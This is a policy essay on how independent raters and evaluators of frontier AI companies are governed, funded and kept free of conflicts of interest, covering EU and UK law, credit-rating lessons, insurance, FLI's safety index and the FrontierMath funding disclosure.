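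The European Parliament and Council state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the AI Act. The Commission must publish its view of whether a code is adequate, and companies can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance. A company that breaks its promise to evaluators does not automatically break the law, but the AI Office will want to know how else it met its duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

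### Experts whom the Commission appoints

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check whether the developer complies with the Act when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk (*Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations on its behalf.

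The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these appointments. It dates from 20 July and took effect on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website. The Commission can pick experts through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, through ordinary EU procurement, or directly from its scientific panel.

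The Commission may demand far more access than evaluators have had so far. This can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), its source code, the infrastructure that runs it, and the means to inspect and change the model's state during a test. The Commission may ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, and more. It can also require the developer to turn off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers are doing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

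When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria.

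This restriction is hard to reconcile with the Code of Practice, which encourages developers to hire the same few specialists whom the Commission might need. Organisations such as Apollo Research and METR gain their skill by working with the companies, and even an unpaid access agreement could count as a contractual relationship. The Commission will probably have to accept some past ties or go without the most experienced testers. University researchers and nonprofits that have never tested for a developer will appear more independent, but most will have less experience.

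Experts must also keep what they learn confidential. A rating body that accepted an appointment could learn whether a company's safety claims were true but be unable to use that knowledge in its next index. A sensible body would decide before accepting whether and how to grade that company in the meantime.

An expert's report is not binding. If the Commission intends to fine the developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. In urgent cases it can act sooner, and may temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act.

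### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to Foxxe Labs' blog post *EU AI Act Enforcement Machinery Goes Live with Scientific Panel Appointment*. Members sit as individuals, so an organisation cannot join, but one of its staff could if they are independent of AI providers.

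Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the strictest rules. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts, and can use information the panel gathered on its own initiative. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

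The Commission may then use its full powers, including an Article 92 evaluation, but does not have to. Alerts are still the most promising way for a published rating to influence an EU investigation. An index could draw a panel member's attention to a company, and the panel could cite the evidence behind the grade. The panel would have to make its own case, however, because a D in existential safety does not identify a concrete risk from a particular model.

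### What a rating body can do without a role

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products already on sale. FLI, a parent or a competitor could do this. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to an investigation or a decision.

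Since the Omnibus, the AI Office has been the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also makes the underlying model. Complaints about ChatGPT or Gemini as products should therefore presumably go to the AI Office. If a national authority asks the office to act on such a system, the office has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why. It can also fine these systems' providers. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, puts the maximum penalty for a continuing breach at 5% of average daily turnover per day.

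Article 85 is poorly suited to complaints about duties that apply to the model itself, such as assessing systemic risk, which are closer to what FLI grades. The Act gives only downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, a formal right to complain about breaches of those duties. If such a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before dropping the case. A rating body has no such right, but it can write to the AI Office, which can choose to act on the letter, or help a downstream provider prepare a complaint.

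Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings over a fine agrees that the accused company may get access to them. Normally the company receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential information removed, while its outside lawyers and technical experts may read the whole file unredacted. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances. A rating body that relies on a leaked memo or an anonymous employee should discuss possible disclosure with its source before sending anything to the Commission.

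### Licensing raters: the ESG Ratings Regulation

The AI Act regulates assessors only when they do official work. In financial markets, however, the EU licenses people who publish ratings. It began with credit-rating agencies, and since 2 July 2026 Regulation 2024/3005 has extended licensing to ESG ratings, which score companies or investments on their environmental, social and governance record.

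The definition of an ESG rating covers any opinion or score, whatever the publisher calls it, on a company's environmental, social and human rights, or governance profile, or on its risks or impact in those areas. The opinion or score must rest on an established method and a defined set of rating categories.

A provider based in the EU needs authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, even if it only publishes its ratings on a website. A provider based elsewhere needs a form of EU approval only if it distributes ratings by subscription or contract to certain users in the EU, such as investment firms, larger companies and public authorities. Small providers can instead register with ESMA and meet fewer requirements for up to three years.

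The main exemptions cover ratings not meant for publication or distribution, ratings that financial firms produce for their own use, raw data without a score, and certification not aimed at investment decisions. Ratings that nonprofit organisations publish for non-commercial purposes are also exempt.

Authorised providers must review their methods at least once a year and publish an overview of them, including the data sources and their limits. They must state whether a rating measures risks to the rated company, the company's effect on the world, or both. If they combine environmental, social and governance scores, they must give the weight of each. They generally cannot sell consultancy from the same legal entity.

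The provider must tell a company about its rating at least two full working days before first issuing it, so that the company can point out factual errors. Users and rated companies can complain about the data, how the provider applied its method, or whether the rating fairly represents the company, and someone who did not work on the rating must look into the complaint. ESMA can fine a provider up to 10% of its annual turnover, but neither ESMA nor any other public authority may interfere with a rating's content or method.

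FLI's Summer 2026 index comes close to the definition of an ESG rating. Its letter grades follow a set method and cover governance directly, and its grades for current harms could count as a social factor. A lawyer could argue that preparing for superhuman AI is not an ESG matter, but that argument would be hard to extend to the whole index.

FLI probably falls outside the rules anyway, because it is an American organisation that gives its index away on its website, which does not count as operating in the EU for a provider from outside. SaferAI is based in Paris, so it needs the nonprofit exemption, which it should keep as long as it does not turn its scores into a commercial product. A European company that sold AI safety scores to fund managers would find it much harder to avoid the rules. Product ratings, such as Common Sense Media's, are further from the definition, which concerns companies,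 financial products and public bodies.

Nobody appears to have tested these questions in court. If the EU wanted to license AI safety ratings, its ESG ratings regime would be the obvious model. A careful publisher could tolerate much of it, but the cost would fall mostly on small publishers. An American version would face the First Amendment objection from *Lowe*.

### The United Kingdom: access by negotiation

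The United Kingdom has no AI Act and gives private assessors no official role. It has a public evaluator, the AI Security Institute (AISI). It has encouraged private assessors mainly as an industry.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, the government's term for checking and communicating whether AI systems can be trusted. It valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024 and estimated that it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were reduced. Independent firms made up only a small part of the market. The roadmap proposed supporting them with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million innovation fund, but did not include a licence.

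In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI's job was to build up evidence on the risks.

By October the tone had changed. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess their own systems. AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release, which suggests they might have lost it.

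Two parliamentary committees objected to this dependence on goodwill. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. The committee found that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It called for a single independent oversight body set up by statute.

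The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, dealt more directly with verification. Two of the ten gaps it identified are the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. The committee argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

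The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and stop a release. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change to a system would require a new assessment. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

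Keeping AISI separate from the regulator makes sense, because companies may be less open with a tester that can also punish them, and a regulator that does its own testing may be slow to admit that it missed something. The plan could also give private assessors in Britain their first official work, and the committee hopes that AI assurance will become an export industry. The plan would not affect publishers of indices.

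The government normally takes about two months to answer a committee's report, so a formal reply is not due until January 2027. The closest thing to a reply so far came on 30 November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before senior MPs, including Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee. Burnham set out four principles for AI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, "potentially embedded within the AI labs".

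Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, and asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham answered that people in the companies had told the government that intervention was needed. Experts inside a lab would see far more than outside testers do, but the company could still control what the public learns unless the law specifies who may publish the experts' findings.

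The next day, in the press release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street presented the principles as the basis for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. It asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which developers can currently decline.

### Should assessors answer for their mistakes?

If Parliament requires independent verification, it will have to decide what verifiers owe the public when they make mistakes. The Frankfurt law professor Langenbucher (2026) addresses this question in *AI Gatekeepers* for everyone who checks or certifies compliance with AI laws, including big accounting firms, start-ups and notified bodies.

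The term "gatekeeper" comes from finance. An auditor works for many clients, so its reputation should be worth more than any single client's fee, which gives it good reason to refuse to sign false accounts. This incentive can fail when outsiders cannot detect a bad audit, when one client provides too much of the auditor's income, or when the auditor also sells advice to the client it audits. After credit-rating agencies failed in the 2008 financial crisis, some scholars argued for strict liability, under which a gatekeeper pays, possibly up to a cap, for harm from a client's misconduct even if the gatekeeper was careful.

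Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI assessors, at least for now. Accountants have settled principles, whereas AI researchers do not agree on what "fair" or "explainable" means, and the laws themselves are vague and still changing. The public is also likely to think a certificate covers more than it does. Assessors would face lawsuits they could not reasonably defend, and would respond with excessive and inefficient checking.

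Langenbucher instead proposes two layers of transparency. Assessors would disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and publish only a short certificate or score for each client. That would show companies and lawmakers what assessors expect while protecting trade secrets. Assessors would also need accreditation and independence rules like those for notified bodies, and each client would have something like an audit committee to deal with assessors.

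The argument about unsettled standards is persuasive because nobody can insure sensibly against breaking a rule that does not yet exist. The point about reputation is harder to assess. Langenbucher notes that new firms have little reputation to lose and so have an incentive to hand out generous certificates, but that is also a reason to make them pay for bad ones. Otherwise accreditation would have to deter bad certificates, and that depends on a regulator noticing them. Publishing methods would not help much, since a firm can describe a rigorous method and apply it leniently to a client it wants to keep. An outsider would need the reasoning behind the individual certificate to notice the leniency, and the two-layer scheme would keep most of that reasoning private. The redacted audit reports that Illinois will require should be more useful.

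Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for a publisher such as FLI, which can give the reasons for a grade alongside the grade itself.

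## Keeping funders, staff and reviewers from swaying the grade

Published reasons are useful only if the people who wrote them were free to reach a different conclusion. Every rating body depends on funders, staff and reviewers, and any of them can bias the grade, usually without bribery. An assessor who hopes for another contract, or who has campaigned on the subject for years, can decide every close call the same way and sincerely believe that each decision was fair.

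### When the rated company pays

The company-pays model has its longest record in credit rating, where agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Both agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the grades that the two agencies gave to the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its grades rose to the same level, and the rise came in bonds that promised bigger fees or had weaker credit.

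The stakes grew in the 2000s, when banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to rate them. A bank that failed to get AAA, the top grade, from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The agency usually earned most of its fee only if the bank used the rating. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the crash, reported that Moody's gave AAA to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006.

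Downgrades alone do not prove bias, because the agencies, like most people, also misjudged the housing market. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) offers stronger evidence. It examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are packages of debt sliced by risk, and compared the share that a leading agency rated AAA with the share that its own model supported. The agency's share was often larger, and the usual measures of quality did not explain the difference. The increases were largest for the deals where the model supported the smallest AAA share, and the deals with the largest increases later suffered the worst downgrades.

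AI assessors face the same temptation in a smaller market. California's SB 813 bars designated verifiers from taking fees that depend on the result, but verifiers can still hope that a satisfied client will come back. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions start to doubt an auditor's independence once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. So few companies build the most advanced models that a specialist auditor might need other kinds of work to stay under that threshold.

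An evaluator that refuses a developer's fees may still rely on that developer for early access to models or free computing credits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats an evaluator that runs on a provider's credits as only partly in control of the resources it needs, because the provider can withdraw the credits. An evaluator with a philanthropic grant counts as in control while the grant lasts.

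Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards alternatives to the company-pays model by the end of 2026. American legislators have mostly kept using that model in their drafts. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites as examples the FRONTIER Act, which succeeded the Great American AI Act draft in July, and Connecticut's new pilot, under which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Under such schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier.

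### Donors, subscribers and levies

Most published AI safety ratings depend on donations. Donors rarely ask for a particular grade, but they decide which organisations survive, and they tend to support those whose conclusions they already share. A rating body has a reason to grade the whole industry harshly if its donors fear a catastrophe, and a reason to go easy on a particular AI company if its donors made their money there. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce to support the field as it grows.

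The standard protection is to have several donors, name them and give none of them a say over grades. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that no single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator and that AI companies should have no seats on the evaluator's board. An endowment also helps, because donors cannot threaten to withhold money they have already given.

Subscribers have a better claim to be neutral, because they are paying for information they intend to use. But some, such as investment funds, will own shares in the rated companies and won't want them downgraded. A publisher that depends on subscriptions also has a reason to make its verdicts dramatic. It can limit both pressures by keeping each subscriber's share of its revenue small and releasing grades to all subscribers at once. The harder problem is that any subscriber can share the grades for free, and a paywall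 strong enough to prevent that would shut out the parents and legislators who most need an outside opinion.

A levy makes the industry pay without letting any company choose its assessor. American law already requires listed companies to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose going further and pooling the money for the assessments themselves. One body would decide which assessors were qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it. Neither the companies nor the assessors would help run the fund, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget.

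Koivula, a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, and Tlaie, a fellow at SaferAI, proposed a version that could start without legislation. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million, and the fund would rotate assessors after a set period. A voluntary fund is easier to set up than a mandatory one, but companies can also more easily leave it short of money. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, is funded through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million, but it still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

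The best evidence for central payment comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. For one group of factories, the auditors were assigned at random, drew a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely than auditors under the old system to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the payment rule. Smoke measurements are also much easier to repeat than judgements about a company's safety plans.

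A levy gives power to whoever runs the fund, who may prefer familiar assessors or come under pressure from ministers. Random assignment of assessors and an independent board reduce these risks. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. They looked at nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harms were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check. They did not measure which regimes worked best.

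Levies are a better way to fund compulsory audits than to fund public grades. A body like FLI would gain little independence by replacing its donors with a fund that officials supervise, because the officials might dislike its grades as much as the companies do.

### Rules for the people doing the work

Even when a well-designed fund pays for an assessment, the assessor may own shares in the company. This is a practical problem in AI because many of the people who understand frontier models earned equity by building them, and former employees of private companies often cannot sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit but let others on the team hold some if they disclosed it. This rule would keep the pool of experts from becoming too small, but it would also let people with a financial stake in the company work with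 the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do one narrow technical task as a subcontractor. Kalkar and colleagues would ban verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie blame that income for the auditor's silence when signs of fraud appeared.

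Contracts affect an evaluator's independence as much as shareholdings do. Developers and evaluators now usually negotiate confidential, one-off agreements, so a developer can look for the evaluator who will accept the narrowest scope or the tightest limits on publication. Standard terms would make this harder.

AEF-1, the first attempt at a common standard, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. It belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025 by METR, Transluce (a research nonprofit) and six other organisations. Evaluators need enough access, computing power and time, and they must control their methods and how they present the results. Payment may not depend on the findings. People should not work on an evaluation if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the developer. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts, including financial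 dependence on the developer.

Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves, and nobody can yet fine or expel those who ignore it. It also applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition while worrying about whether the company would invite it back. Adan and colleagues try to capture this pressure by asking who can cut off an evaluator's resources.

That worry has become more pressing since September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess will learn more, but they may also come to like them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators for this reason. It also warns that an assessment could be less credible if the developer has too much control over evaluators' notes and records.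 Security teams will want some of that control because the evaluators may handle the company's most valuable secrets.

The auditors themselves also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB whose standards would need government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation if the work was poor. To check an audit, it might give a second auditor the same access and see whether the conclusions matched. Several governments would appoint board members so that no single government could take over the nonprofit. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar body that would review a mix of randomly chosen, high-stakes and disputed assessments but could not assess AI systems itself.

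Neither body exists. As a stopgap, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reports on the quality of audits. AI companies would then again be among the funders, this time of the checks on auditors.

### Insurers in place of hired verifiers

AI Frontiers argues for replacing hired verifiers with a legal requirement that developers buy liability insurance. Insurers would then assess the risk before selling a policy. AIUC's founders make a similar case for their own certificates, saying that whoever bears the losses has a reason to be strict.

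Insurance can also make up for a developer's weak incentive to spend on safety. The Institute for Law and AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, so homeowners spend too little. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it has a reason to pay for the work. Brundage and colleagues also favour research into payment by insurers, although two of their co-authors work for AIUC.

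The first objection is that insurers cannot see the risks they are supposed to price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they do not know which models a customer runs, how the customer governs them or whether its safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never built a way to verify customers' defences. According to the Institute for Law and AI, early cyber insurers also had little data to learn from, because companies hid most attacks and reported mainly the data breaches that state laws required them to disclose.

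Some insurers would rather not inspect their clients' systems. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an insurer that finds a flaw in a client's network and does nothing about it can face a negligence claim. Others are trying to leave the market. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked the authorities for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Because a law cannot easily force insurers to sell cover, requiring developers to buy it would amount to a ban if no insurer offered it.

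In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht questions whether financial pressure would restrain these companies. Developers who believe they are about to transform human history may regard a future lawsuit as a minor cost. Leicht was writing about schemes that trade private oversight for protection from lawsuits, but his argument also applies to premiums.

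An insurer also has no reason to care about losses beyond the limit of its policy. The case for insurance is therefore strongest for ordinary, frequent losses, such as those from an AI agent that promises customers refunds they are not owed. It is much weaker for the catastrophes that FLI and SaferAI worry about, where one event could bankrupt the insurer. Insurers have their own investors, too. Fortune (2025) reported that the backers of AIUC's $15 million first funding round included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, where AIUC's chief executive had also worked. An insurer with such ties should disclose them whenever it certifies an agent that runs on an Anthropic model.

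### FLI as rater and campaigner

FLI takes donations, campaigns for stricter control of AI, and publishes the best-known grades of the companies it wants controlled. Its largest known gift was cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million on paper, donated in 2021 by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, but his company xAI got an F in the Summer 2026 index, so his gift does not seem to have helped its grade.

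FLI also has less obvious ties that could favor the companies it grades. Jaan Tallinn, one of its five co-founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic has the index's highest grade. Another co-founder, Victoria Krakovna, became a researcher at Google DeepMind, which came third. There is no sign that either of them influenced the grading, and SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first. But the "absence of conflicts of interest" claimed in the index's method section covers only the review panel, and readers should be able to find the founders' ties next to the grades. FLI asks companies in its survey to report their outside evaluators' financial and governance ties, so it should be willing to disclose its own.

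Companies are more likely to complain that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) marks them down for disagreeing with it. One of the 37 indicators in FLI's index is whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which FLI organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Another indicator is whether the company answered FLI's survey. Both are in the information-sharing domain, although a company could publish everything it knows and still oppose a ban.

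A third indicator covers companies' positions on AI safety laws, some of which FLI has lobbied for. Not answering the survey can also hurt a company twice, because it loses the point for that indicator and the chance to supply evidence for other domains.

FLI set no fixed weights within domains, so nobody outside the panel knows how much each indicator counted. If the ten information-sharing indicators counted equally, each could change a company's overall score by at most 0.07 on FLI's 0 to 4.3 scale. Anthropic would still rank above OpenAI, which it leads by 0.38, but some letter grades could change. Anthropic finished 0.04 short of a B-, OpenAI 0.02 short of a C+, and xAI 0.05 short of a D-. Some rankings could change too, since Z.ai, which answered the survey, scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

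The panel is open to a similar charge. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. In December 2024 Encode asked a court to let it support Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. David Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and Stuart Russell signed the Superintelligence Statement. FLI chose all seven reviewers, selected the indicators and collected most of the evidence. It keeps individual grades confidential, and not every reviewer graded every domain. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the others or whether Revanur graded OpenAI.

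FLI's defenders have good answers to part of this. Six of the seven reviewers are university academics, and their views are public, which makes them easier to allow for than a hidden payment. It would be hard to find experts with no opinion on the subject, and a panel that excluded everyone worried about AI would also be slanted. Reviewers were free to give the endorsement indicator no weight. Confidential grades also protect academics who may later need a company's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues think that experts' judgements, including those based on private knowledge, can help the public compare companies.

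Disclosure and a separate panel are probably enough to support FLI's ranking, which mostly rests on large differences that another organisation partly confirmed. They are not enough for the endorsement indicator, because agreement with FLI's policy is not evidence of openness, whatever FLI discloses. FLI could drop the indicator, or publish the scores with and without it. It could also release the individual grades without names, and ask reviewers not to grade any company that their own organisation is fighting in court.

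A bigger step would be to separate the index from FLI's campaigning. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and carmakers, has one committee to oversee research and another to review it, both independent of the sponsors. At Meta's Oversight Board, trustees must agree before anyone can end a member's contract. Similar rules for the index would let its staff publish a grade that embarrassed FLI's campaigners, such as a high mark for a company that had lobbied against them.

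### The secret behind a mathematics benchmark

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI revealed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

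Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that the contract had barred the group from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that the group should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI withheld some solutions so that it could check scores itself. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

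The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the problem set and computing power had also changed. But Epoch AI gave people good reason to suspect cheating, even if the work was honest, by agreeing to keep OpenAI's funding secret until OpenAI had announced a record score. If it had disclosed the funding in November, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have discounted the December score.

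### A checklist for outsiders

None of these questions requires inside knowledge, and a rating body that refuses to answer one of them has told you something too.

1. Who pays, and how much? Look for named funders with amounts. If one of them supplies more than about a tenth of the income, ask whether the rating body could survive losing it.
2. What does it get for free? Early access to models and computing credits count as support from the company that provides them.
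3. Who can dismiss the people in charge of the ratings? It should not be a funder, a rated company or the head of a campaign.
4. Do any founders, directors, staff or reviewers own shares in a rated company, or have they recently worked for one? Be wary of a general claim that there are no conflicts unless it says what would count as one.
5. Does the rating body sell advice, certificates or insurance to the companies it rates?
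6. Do any of the criteria reward companies for agreeing with the rating body or cooperating with it? Take them out and see whether the order changes.
7. Can you see how far the reviewers disagreed, even if their names are missing?
8. Could a company or funder read, delay or edit the findings before publication, and does any contract stop the rating body from saying so?
9. Did the disclosures appear with the first result, or after somebody asked?

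## Gathering evidence that outsiders can check

An independent reviewer with bad evidence will still give an unreliable grade. Anyone who disputes a grade will ask where each fact came from, how old it is and whether they can look it up themselves. FLI's Summer 2026 index is a good test case because FLI published the evidence sheets its reviewers used, along with the companies' survey answers.

### How FLI built its file

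The Future of Life Institute began with what the companies had published, including system cards, research papers, safety policies and interviews with their leaders. It applied the same search rules to every company and preferred a company's own documents to secondhand accounts of them. That preference helps in a dispute because a company will find it hard to contest its own statements.

Companies seldom publish facts that embarrass them, so FLI also used press reports and other outside evidence. For example, Meta's written whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising the company. Allegations are weaker evidence than documents, and a rating body that states one as fact may have to defend it in court. The rating body should record who made the allegation and how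 the company replied.

FLI next collected results from benchmarks, standard sets of tests that outside organisations run on many models. It noted the model version and retrieval date for each result so that anyone can repeat the search. These results have the major advantage that companies do not write them, but the coverage was patchy. None of the four benchmark sources had a result for Meta's Muse Spark. For xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the benchmarks covered a newer model than the safety documents did. For example, reviewers read about the risk testing of Grok 4.1 but saw benchmark scores for Grok 4.3.

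FLI emailed its survey to the companies on 20 April 2026 and did not count new facts after its evidence cut-off of 3 June. It told the companies not to include confidential information, because it would publish every answer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Outsiders can compare their answers with information that comes out later, but the survey could not collect the confidential facts that would settle most disputes.

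The most believable survey answers were those that made a company look worse. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using the model widely before outside testers finished their work, and Z.ai disclosed that it had commissioned no outside testing. FLI then criticised OpenAI for leaving the period of internal use largely unassessed. A company that ignored the survey could not attract that criticism, so companies have a reason to ignore it.

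A shared cut-off date stops one company from getting credit for late improvements that its competitors had no chance to match. It also makes a grade go out of date quickly. The sheets on Anthropic's risk testing covered Claude Opus 4.7. By the time FLI published on 7 July, Anthropic had released the more capable Fable 5, and the US government had ordered the company to suspend access to it.

Publishing the file lets outsiders catch mistakes, and FLI's contains several. FLI describes a 35-question survey, but the survey's introduction and the total across its four parts both give 34. In the published answers, OpenAI's reply on whether it released the same model version it had tested appears to be a copy of Google DeepMind's, since it discusses Gemini. The reviewers' sheet gives the opposite answer for OpenAI. FLI's summary also praises Meta for bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) that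 cover catastrophic risks, but its evidence sheet lists Meta's programme as covering only privacy and security.

The most worrying error in the sheet is an accuracy of 0.00 for Google's model on a Stanford test of social bias. The result was almost certainly missing, because the model's reported average of 0.87 across five tests is the average of the other four. A reviewer who took the zero literally would have thought the model got every question wrong.

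### Grading companies on their word

FLI assumes that official reports are truthful, so its grades are conditional. Anthropic's B- for its safety framework means that the framework deserves a B- if Anthropic has described it accurately. FLI can catch a weak promise or a contradiction between two documents, but a company that consistently described a test it had never run would get the same credit as one that ran it.

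This assumption affects the top of the table more than the bottom. Anthropic publishes a great deal, so its lead depends on many statements that readers have to take on trust. Mistral is last mostly because of what it has not published.

Conversely, a company may do more than it discloses. Z.ai told FLI that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but has not published it because the field is changing fast and much remains uncertain. The reviewers gave Z.ai an F for existential safety. Nobody outside Z.ai can judge how good the plan is, and FLI acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

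The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. Chinese companies must file security assessments with regulators and make fewer voluntary public promises than American ones, so FLI gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to keep them from treating every missing document as neglect.

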